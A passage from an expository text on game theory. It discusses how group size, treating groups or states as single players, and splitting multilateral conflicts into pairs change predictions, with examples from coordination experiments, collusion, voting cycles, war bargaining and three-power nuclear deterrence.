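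Players may also differ in their payoffs or abilities. *Exploiting Approximate Symmetry for Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that learning methods can still find an approximate equilibrium when players are roughly alike and their payoffs meet a condition called monotonicity. Part of the remaining error is a bias from treating the players as identical.

Monotonicity roughly means that a choice, such as going out in a pandemic, becomes less attractive as more people make it. Fast methods exist for some mean-field games with this property. Yardim and colleagues proved that without monotonicity, finding a mean-field equilibrium can be PPAD-complete, which makes it as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium of an ordinary game.

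When people want to make the same choice as others, a mean-field game can have several equilibria. In an example from *Large Robust Games* (Kalai, 2002), people choose between two computers, I and M. Each person is equally likely to prefer either one, and gets 0.1 for choosing their favourite plus 0.9 times the share of others who make the same choice. Everyone choosing I is an equilibrium, as is everyone choosing M, and so is everyone choosing their favourite. The average payoff is 0.95 in the first two and 0.55 in the third, but all three satisfy the mean-field conditions, so those conditions don't show which one to expect.

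### Why large games can be easier than small ones

Five influential players can be harder to analyse than a thousand people with little influence. Suppose five people play the pandemic game and each goes out with probability 0.6. About 65% of the time, at least one of them could gain 0.1 or more by changing their decision after seeing what the others did. With 1,001 people, the chance that anyone could gain that much is less than one in a billion. So an analyst of the smaller game has to know whether people can watch each other before deciding, but this hardly matters in the larger game.

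Ehud Kalai (2004) proved a general version of this in *Large Robust Games*. In a broad class of large games, every equilibrium when all players move at once remains an approximate equilibrium if they move in turn, see some of the others' choices, talk beforehand or revise their decisions. The chance that any player will ever have much to gain by abandoning their strategy falls exponentially as the number of players grows.

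For example, in the equilibrium where everyone picks their favourite computer, someone who prefers M would do better with I if more than about 55.6% of the others had chosen I. With ten others, this happens by chance 38% of the time, so it matters a great deal who chooses first. With 100 others it happens 14% of the time, and with 1,000 about once in 4,500 times.

This does not help an analyst choose among the three equilibria, since all are robust in this sense. Kalai's theorem also has conditions, which Gradwohl and Kalai set out. The numbers of actions and player types must be finite, payoffs must not depend on which particular opponents make each choice, and no player may have much influence on another's payoff. Later work dropped the condition about particular opponents, so the theorem can cover some networks.

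Another condition is that players' types, meaning their private information and preferences, are independent of one another. Gradwohl and Kalai show what can go wrong without independence, using the example of a television programme that is equally likely to be good or bad. Two-thirds of people know which it is and go out only if it is bad. The other third don't know, and want to go out only if fewer than half of the others do. If the programme is bad, about two-thirds of the population is out, so the uninformed third should stay at home. If it is good, at most about a third is out, so they should go out. Whatever they decide, many of them will often regret it, however large the population is.

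In large games, some people can also ignore the equilibrium without much effect on everyone else. In the pandemic game with 1,001 people, 50 people who behave unpredictably can change anyone else's payoff from going out by at most 0.05. But if 300 people agree to go out together, the expected share of people outside rises from 60% to 72%, and the expected payoff from going out falls from 0.4 to 0.28. Someone deciding whether to go out would then need to know about the agreement.

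## Groups of people and states analysed as single players

Experiments can test some of these simplifications directly. Researchers can run the same game with two people and with more, or replace individual players with groups. They can't run such experiments on states, so the evidence about states comes from historical records and from models that add a third side.

### From pairs to larger groups

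In 1990 the economists John Van Huyck, Raymond Battalio and Richard Beil published an experiment on whether people can coordinate without talking. Each person privately picks a whole number from 1 to 7 and earns, in dollars,

0.60 + 0.20 × (the lowest number anyone picks) − 0.10 × (own number).

Each person earns $1.30 if everyone picks 7 and $0.70 if everyone picks 1. Everyone picking the same number is a Nash equilibrium for any number, because a person who switches alone loses at least ten cents. Nobody has a reason to let the others down, unlike in the twelve-person fund, where each person gained by not paying. The only risk in picking 7 is that somebody else picks a low number.

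Seven groups of 14 to 16 people played ten rounds in which each person picked a number. After each round, they learned the lowest number anyone in their group had picked. In the first round, 31% picked 7 and 2% picked 1. By the tenth round, 72% picked 1, and the lowest number was 1 in every group. When two people played together repeatedly, most pairs settled on 7. Results were mixed when people changed partners every round.

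A calculation shows why group size matters so much. Suppose people consider only 7 and 1, and each of the others picks 7 with probability p. Picking 1 earns $0.70 for certain. Picking 7 earns $1.30 if all the others also pick 7 and $0.10 if anyone does not, so it earns more on average only if the chance that all the others pick 7 is above one half.

| People in the group | How likely each of the others must be to pick 7 |
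|---|---|
| 2 | 50% |
| 3 | 71% |
| 5 | 84% |
| 16 | 95.5% |

Crawford (1997) points out in *Learning Dynamics, Lock-in, and Equilibrium Selection in Experimental Coordination Games* that the participants were uncertain only about one another's choices. In *An "Evolutionary" Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil's Experimental Results*, Crawford (1991) argues that standard ways of choosing among equilibria do not explain the results. Crawford finds that they better fit an idea from the biologist John Maynard Smith, who asked whether a population could resist a few individuals who behave differently. If one of 16 people switches from 7 to 1, that person loses $0.60 but everyone else loses $1.20. The switcher now earns the most, so people who copy success will switch too. In a large population that plays in pairs, a switcher harms only one partner and earns less than most other people,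 so switching does not spread.

Large groups can do better if they start small. In 2006 the economist Roberto Weber had pairs establish a high number, then slowly added people. The newcomers could see the earlier rounds. Some of these groups kept choosing high numbers at sizes where groups that start large usually fail. An analyst would therefore need to know a group's history as well as its size.

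### How many firms can collude

Firms that compete on quantity face a different problem, since each can gain by breaking an agreement. In the Cournot model used earlier for mergers, the firms' joint profit is highest when their total output is ½. The table shows total output in equilibrium and how much a firm could add to its profit in one round by breaking an agreement to split an output of ½ equally.

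| Firms | Total output in equilibrium | Extra profit from breaking the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.67 | 12.5% |
| 3 | 0.75 | 33% |
| 4 | 0.80 | 56% |
| 5 | 0.83 | 80% |

*Two are few and four are many*, a 2004 paper by the economists Steffen Huck, Hans-Theo Normann and Jörg Oechssler, reports an experiment on how the number of firms in a market affects collusion. Participants played the firms in markets of two, three, four or five, and faced the same rivals for 25 rounds. Firms colluded in some of the two-firm markets. Markets with three firms usually produced about the equilibrium quantity, while those with four or five never settled into collusion and often produced more.

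Later work has mostly agreed. *Market Concentration and Incentives to Collude in Cournot Oligopoly Experiments* lists several experiments in which two firms held output down more than four did, including one where collusion increased as the number of firms fell from six to four and from four to two. The difference between two and three firms is less clear. One comparison found slightly more collusion with two, and another found no statistically significant difference among managers. These results are for firms that cannot talk to each other.

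When researchers extended the game from 25 rounds to 1,200, giving firms more time to learn to trust one another, pairs of firms slowly moved toward collusion, but no four-firm market became permanently collusive. Average output in the four-firm markets stayed above the equilibrium quantity throughout. So the two-firm case is a poor guide to larger markets because it overstates how much firms collude.

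### When the two-player game is easier but people still miss the answer

In a guessing game, everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and the prize goes to whoever is closest to two-thirds of the average. Zero is the equilibrium choice for any number of players, but with three or more, a player who picks it can lose. If the numbers are 0, 30 and 60, the average is 30 and the target is 20, so the player who picked 30 wins.

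With two players, the lower number always wins. Suppose the choices are x and y, with x below y. The target is (x + y)/3, which lies below the midpoint (x + y)/2 and is therefore closer to x. A player who chooses zero can never lose, and so does not need to think about the opponent.

This makes the two-player game a useful test of whether people can work out the equilibrium. In a large group, people who pick a positive number may have worked it out but doubted that the others would. With a single opponent, that doubt is no reason to pick a positive number. As an example of such doubt in a large group, Grosskopf and Nagel (2007), in *Rational Reasoning or Adaptive Behavior?*, cite a newspaper contest in which almost half of the readers who sent comments identified zero as the equilibrium. Of those, 80% picked something else because they expected other readers to.

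Yet only 13 of 132 students picked zero in their first two-player round, and 28 picked a number above 50. Grosskopf and Nagel (2008) report in *The two-person beauty contest* that a large majority of a more sophisticated group, economic researchers at conferences, also did not pick zero.

The students then played nine more rounds with the same partner. What they learned depended on what they saw.

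| Information after each round | Share picking zero in round ten |
|---|---|
| the partner's number | 74% |
| only whether they had won | 26% |
| nothing | 25% |

Another set of students played in a large group first and then in pairs. They raised their numbers when they moved to pairs, which someone who understood the two-player game would have no reason to do. Grosskopf and Nagel conclude that most people start from a number that stands out and adjust to what they see. Reducing the game to two players made the solution easy to prove, but the solution still did not predict well what beginners do.

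### Groups in place of individuals

Another assumption is that a family, firm or committee will play as a person would. Psychologists have tested it mostly with games like the prisoner's dilemma. In a typical experiment, three people on each side talk among themselves and agree on whether to cooperate, sometimes after representatives of the two sides have met. The researchers compare the groups' choices with those of individuals who face the same payoffs.

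*Beyond the Group Mind* (Wildschut, Pinter and colleagues, 2003) found that groups were generally more competitive than individuals across 130 such comparisons, and attributes the difference to greater fear and greed. In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, a player who expects the other to cooperate may defect out of greed, to get 1 instead of 0.6. A player who expects the other to defect may defect out of fear, to get 0.2 instead of 0. People may trust another group less than another person, and members who want more for their own side can present this as loyalty.

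The difference between teams and individuals can depend on how long the game lasts. In 2016 the economists John Kagel and Peter McGee had two-person teams and individuals play a prisoner's dilemma for a fixed number of rounds. Teams cooperated less at first, as the psychologists' results would suggest, but they soon cooperated as much as individuals or more. In their recorded discussions, team members worked out that cooperating early would earn them more. An analyst who relied on results from single rounds would have expected teams to keep cooperating less than individuals.

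In several other games, groups come closer to the textbook prediction than individuals do. In the ultimatum game, one side proposes how to divide a sum of money, and if the other side rejects the proposal, both get nothing. If both care only about money, the proposer should offer very little and the other side should accept. The psychologists Gary Bornstein and Ilan Yaniv found in 1998 that groups of three offered less than individuals did and were willing to accept less. In the guessing game, Martin Kocher and Matthias Sutter found in 2005 that groups did no better than individuals in the first round but moved toward zero faster. Teams have also done better than individuals at reaching the high-paying outcome in coordination games like that of Van Huyck and colleagues.

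Group discussion seems to help people notice which choices give them higher payoffs, and this can make them more selfish in one game and more cooperative in another. Treating a group as a single self-interested player may therefore be more accurate than treating an individual that way. The groups studied were small, however, and their members had the same payoffs and little to disagree about except how to play.

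### A majority with no consistent ranking

When members of a group disagree, they face a problem that better reasoning cannot solve. Suppose three board members vote on whether to accept an offer, keep talking or walk away.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Member 1** | accept | keep talking | walk away |
| **Member 2** | keep talking | walk away | accept |
| **Member 3** | walk away | accept | keep talking |

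Each member has a sensible ranking. Member 3, for example, would like to walk away, but would rather accept now than spend months talking. Yet two of the three members prefer accepting to talking, two prefer talking to walking away, and two prefer walking away to accepting. The French mathematician Condorcet described such cycles in majority preferences in 1785.

Game theory needs a payoff for each outcome. No set of payoffs can represent this board's preferences, because accepting would need a higher payoff than talking, talking a higher payoff than walking away, and walking away a higher payoff than accepting.

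The board will still reach a decision, but it depends on the voting procedure. If the members first vote between two options and then put the winner against the remaining one, the option left out of the first vote always wins, so a chair who sets the order can obtain any of the three results. Members who look ahead can change the result. Suppose the first vote is between accepting and talking. Member 1 sees that accepting would lose to walking away in the second vote, so Member 1 votes for talking, which then wins both votes.

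If each member's ranking is drawn at random, three members choosing among three options produce a cycle in only 12 of the 216 possible combinations of rankings, or about 6%, though the chance rises with more options. Cycles cannot occur when the options lie along a line, such as low, medium and high spending, and every member prefers options closer to their favourite on either side of it. The board's majority choice is then the middle member's favourite. But changing the voting rule does not remove the problem in general. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that, with three or more options, the only way to combine members' rankings into a group ranking that meets a short list of mild conditions is to adopt one member's ranking.

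An analyst who treats a group as a single player needs reason to think that its members mostly agree, that their disagreements lie along a single dimension, or that one member decides for the group.

### States and their domestic politics

Models of international relations often treat a state as one decision-maker with one set of goals, which political scientists call the unitary-actor assumption. Levy (2017) argues in *War and Peace* that understanding war requires understanding why decision-makers choose force over other means. A unitary model attributes that choice to "Germany" or "China" and leaves out the cabinet, army, parliament and public.

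In 1988, the political scientist Robert Putnam proposed an alternative, the two-level game. Leaders negotiate with each other at one level, and at the other each must get the agreement approved at home. Each side's win-set is the set of agreements that would win approval at home, and a deal is possible only if the win-sets overlap.

Suppose countries A and B are dividing gains worth 100. A's parliament would approve any deal that gives A at least 40, and B's would approve any that gives B at least 30, so A can get between 40 and 70. If A's parliament raises its minimum to 60, the range shrinks to between 60 and 70. A's negotiator can then credibly refuse anything lower and may get a better deal. If the parliament demands 75, no deal is possible, even if both leaders want one. Domestic opposition can strengthen a negotiator or prevent a deal, and a model that treated each country as a single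 player with only its leader's goals would miss both effects.

Putnam's main example was the Bonn summit of 1978, where West Germany agreed to stimulate its economy and the United States agreed to let its domestic oil price rise. Some officials in each government had already wanted these policies but lacked the support to carry them out. The agreement strengthened those officials against their opponents at home.

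A win-set also avoids some of the problems with majority cycles, because the analyst only needs to know which deals would beat no deal. On the three-member board, walking away beats accepting by two votes to one, so that offer is outside the board's win-set, even though the board has no consistent ranking of all three options.

In most models that include domestic politics, it helps states reveal their resolve and avoid war, as Gallop (2017) notes in *More dangerous than dyads*. But it can also add confusion, because leaders in a crisis have to guess what their rival's allies will do. *Domestic uncertainty, third-party resolve, and international conflict* (2018) argues that political change inside such an ally makes the two sides more likely to reach inconsistent estimates of their strength and resolve, and so more likely to fight.

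### Splitting wars and alliances into pairs

Even when each state counts as one player, researchers often analyse only two at a time. They build a data set with one row per year for each pair of countries, called a dyad, and estimate how trade, distance or shared democracy affects the chance of war. They treat what happens in one pair as independent of what happens in the others, apart from the factors they include.

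In a data set that records each pair of opposing states separately, a war between five allies and three enemies becomes 15 wars. *A Critique of Dyadic Design* (Cranmer and Desmarais, 2015) reports that the two world wars count as more than 500 wars in such data, over half of the twentieth-century total. The data also treat Germany's wars with Poland and Britain in 1939 as unrelated, although Britain gave the invasion of Poland as its main reason for fighting.

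The number of pairs in an alliance also grows faster than its membership. A pact with 12 members contains 66 pairs, and one with 32 contains 496. Chicago Policy Review's *How Should We Understand Alliance Formation in a Multilateral World?* reports that about 90% of the alliance ties between pairs of countries from 1815 to 2003 came from pacts with more than two members.

Besides double counting, this can produce false effects. Cranmer and Desmarais simulated 500 networks of economic sanctions among 25 countries, where a country that already faced some sanctions attracted more, up to a point. They then created a measure of shared interests, which was higher for two countries that faced sanctions from the same others. By design, shared interests had no effect on who imposed sanctions on whom. But countries that many others sanction tend to have sanctioners in common, so the measure was correlated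 with sanctions. An analysis by pairs wrongly found an effect 10 to 15 percentage points more often than a model that included the real process. A network model with the wrong kind of dependence did about as badly as the analysis by pairs, so adding more players helps only if the analyst describes their connections correctly.

Poast (2010), in *(Mis)Using Dyadic Data to Analyze Multilateral Events*, used simulations to show that splitting many-sided events into pairs of states biases the results. Poast proposes giving each possible group of states, whatever its size, one row in the dataset. Among 100 states there are 4,950 possible pairs, 161,700 groups of three and nearly four million groups of four. Researchers can keep the dataset manageable by including all the groups that formed an alliance and a random sample of those that did not.

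Recording each many-sided war only once can change published findings. Many studies have concluded that democracies are more likely to win their wars. *Reassessing the democratic advantage in interstate wars using k-adic datasets* repeats some of these studies with one record per war and finds several changes in the results.

Defenders of analysis by pairs reply that every choice of unit simplifies. Diehl and Wright (2016), in *A conditional defense of the dyadic approach*, argue that treating conflict as an interaction between two states remains a useful simplification for several central questions, and that whether it is the best one depends on the question and the theory. A border dispute that no other country cares about may have only two sides. Cranmer and Desmarais accept analysis by pairs if the pairs do not affect one another, or if whatever the analyst leaves out is unrelated to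 the factors under study. They also accept it if each pair depends only on what other pairs did in earlier periods and the analyst includes that history. They doubt that the first two conditions often hold in world politics, though they suspect that many published conclusions are correct anyway.

The other reply is that researchers can keep the pairs and correct the uncertainty. If the United States has a recession, its trade with Britain and its trade with France may both fall, so the two figures are not independent evidence. If each figure has a variance of 1 and their correlation is ½, their average has a variance of 0.75, whereas treating them as independent would give 0.5.

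Carlson, Incerti and Aronow (2021), in *Dyadic Clustering in International Relations*, applied such a correction to 22 studies from a leading journal, with 691 estimates of main interest. The published standard errors, which measure the uncertainty of an estimate, were on average about half the corrected size. If the standard error of an estimate of 3 doubles from 1 to 2, a result that looked secure could easily be due to chance. Even so, 67% of the statistically significant findings stayed significant.

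That is fairly good news for the existing research, but it answers only part of the criticism. The correction covers only pairs that share a country. If an alliance between two states prompts two rivals to form their own, the correction still treats the alliances as independent, so Carlson and colleagues regard their figures as a lower limit on the problem. A larger standard error also cannot fix a biased estimate, like those in the simulated sanctions networks.

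### How a third state can make peace impossible

In the standard bargaining model of war, fighting is costly, so two states that know each other's strength and can keep their promises always have some settlement that both prefer to war. War between two states therefore has to be explained by something such as bluffing or an agreement that one side could not be trusted to keep. Gallop showed that such a settlement may not exist when there are three states.

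In Gallop's model, states disagree about a policy, which is a point on a line. A state's loss from a policy is the distance between that policy and its own preferred point. The winner of a war imposes its preferred point, and every state that fights suffers an additional loss. The chance of winning is proportional to strength.

Suppose three equally strong states, L, M and R, prefer policies at 0, 0.2 and 1, and would lose 0.05, 0.2 and 0.32 respectively from fighting a war. If L fought M alone, the policy would end up at 0 or 0.2 with equal probability. L would lose an average of 0.1 from the policy plus 0.05 from the war, so it would accept any settlement up to 0.15. By the same calculation, M would accept anything from 0 to 0.5. Any two of the three states could settle if the third did not exist.

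| States in the dispute | Settlements that both prefer to war |
|---|---|
| L and M | 0 to 0.15 |
| L and R | 0.18 to 0.55 |
| M and R | 0.28 to 0.80 |

When all three states are present, one policy has to satisfy them all, and each can choose whom to attack. L's best target is M. R would stay out of that war, because its average loss would be 0.90 if it stayed out and 0.92 if it joined. L therefore rejects any policy above 0.15. R's best target is L. M would stay out of that war too, and R's average loss would be 0.5 + 0.32 = 0.82. R therefore rejects any policy below 0.18, so no policy satisfies both L and R.

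When no offer can satisfy everyone, the proposal in Gallop's model is the middle state's preferred point, here 0.2. L attacks M and R stands aside, although nobody has bluffed or broken a promise.

This war is still wasteful, because it brings average losses of 0.15 to L, 0.30 to M and 0.90 to R, while a policy of 0.14 would reduce these losses to 0.14, 0.06 and 0.86. But at 0.14, R would attack L in the hope of a better outcome. For every possible war in this example, there is a policy that all three states prefer, yet under every policy at least one state has a reason to attack.

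The third state can also prevent war. Suppose R would lose only 0.29 from fighting itself. Its average loss from joining a war between L and M would then be 0.89, slightly less than the 0.90 from watching, so L could expect a three-sided war if it attacked M. L's average loss in that war would be 0.45, so it would accept any policy up to 0.45. R would accept anything from 0.21, which leaves a wide range of peaceful settlements. The small fall in R's loss from fighting makes its threat to join credible, which turns an unavoidable war into peace.

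Gallop solved the model for 6,888,000 combinations of preferences, strengths and costs, and 75,051 of them, about 1%, ended in war. Wars were more common when the states' preferences were further apart and less common when their strengths were more unequal. The 1% is a share of the combinations tested, not an estimate of how often real disputes end in war. In the historical data Gallop cites, 15% of military disputes with more than two states became wars, compared with 2% of those with two. Some of that gap may arise because serious disputes draw in more countries.

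The result depends on what the states are disputing and how well allies fight together. If the states are dividing something like territory, and each cares only about its own share, Gallop proves that some division always satisfies all three. When allies fight much better together than their separate strengths would suggest, the model behaves like the two-player version and war disappears. With a smaller advantage, wars become rarer but tend to involve more states.

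Bluffing can make a third party even more dangerous. *Rationalist Explanations for Two-Front War* models a central state with an enemy on either side. War can break out on both fronts even if only one enemy has secret information. Once one war has begun, the other enemy may join while the central state is busy, or the central state may attack that enemy first to improve its position.

### Nuclear deterrence with three powers

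The classic models of nuclear deterrence have two sides because the Cold War had two large arsenals. In 2025 the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated that Russia and the United States each had more than 5,000 warheads, including retired ones, and that China had about 600 and was adding to them quickly. New START, the last treaty to limit the Russian and American arsenals, expired in February 2026. It had never covered China.

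Two rivals can agree on parity. Three cannot if each wants to match the other two combined. With arsenals of a, b and c, this would require

a ≥ b + c, b ≥ a + c and c ≥ a + b.

Adding the three conditions gives a + b + c ≥ 2(a + b + c), which is possible only if all three arsenals are zero. Trying to meet the conditions leads to an endless arms race. The defence analyst Andrew Krepinevich made a version of this argument in *Foreign Affairs* in 2022.

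One objection is that deterrence does not require parity, only enough weapons to retaliate after an attack. As an invented example, suppose each missile carries one warhead, each attacking warhead destroys its target 70% of the time, and a country wants 100 missiles to survive. If one equally armed rival fires everything, 30% of the missiles survive, so the country needs 334. If two such rivals attack together, each missile faces two warheads and only 9% survive, so the country needs 1,112. All three powers can meet that requirement at once, but each needs more than three times as many missiles as it would against one rival. If the country has 100 warheads on submarines that nobody can find, the third power makes no difference to this calculation.

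The larger number also depends on the assumption that both rivals would attack together, the same pessimistic assumption that gives A a value of −1 in the odd-one-out game. If they would not, a third power might even discourage a first strike, because a country that fired all its missiles at one rival would have none left to deter the other.

Some historical evidence supports the pessimists. Motin (2024), in *Two's Company, Three's a Crowd*, argues that systems with three great powers have been more warlike than those with two or with many, and that the two weaker powers usually ally against the strongest. Today that would mean Russia and China allying against the United States, the combination that American planners worry about most. But most great-power wars took place before nuclear weapons existed, and the pattern may not hold among states that could not survive losing a war.

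The right number of sides may also depend on the dispute. Gallop treats the Taiwan Strait as a game among China, Taiwan and the United States, and leaves out Russia. In that account, if China could be sure of fighting Taiwan alone, it would rather attack than accept the policies that Taiwan and the United States would agree to. It tolerates a moderate policy because it expects that the United States would join a war. Merging Taiwan and the United States into one player would assume that American help is certain, but doubt about that help is a large part of the dispute.
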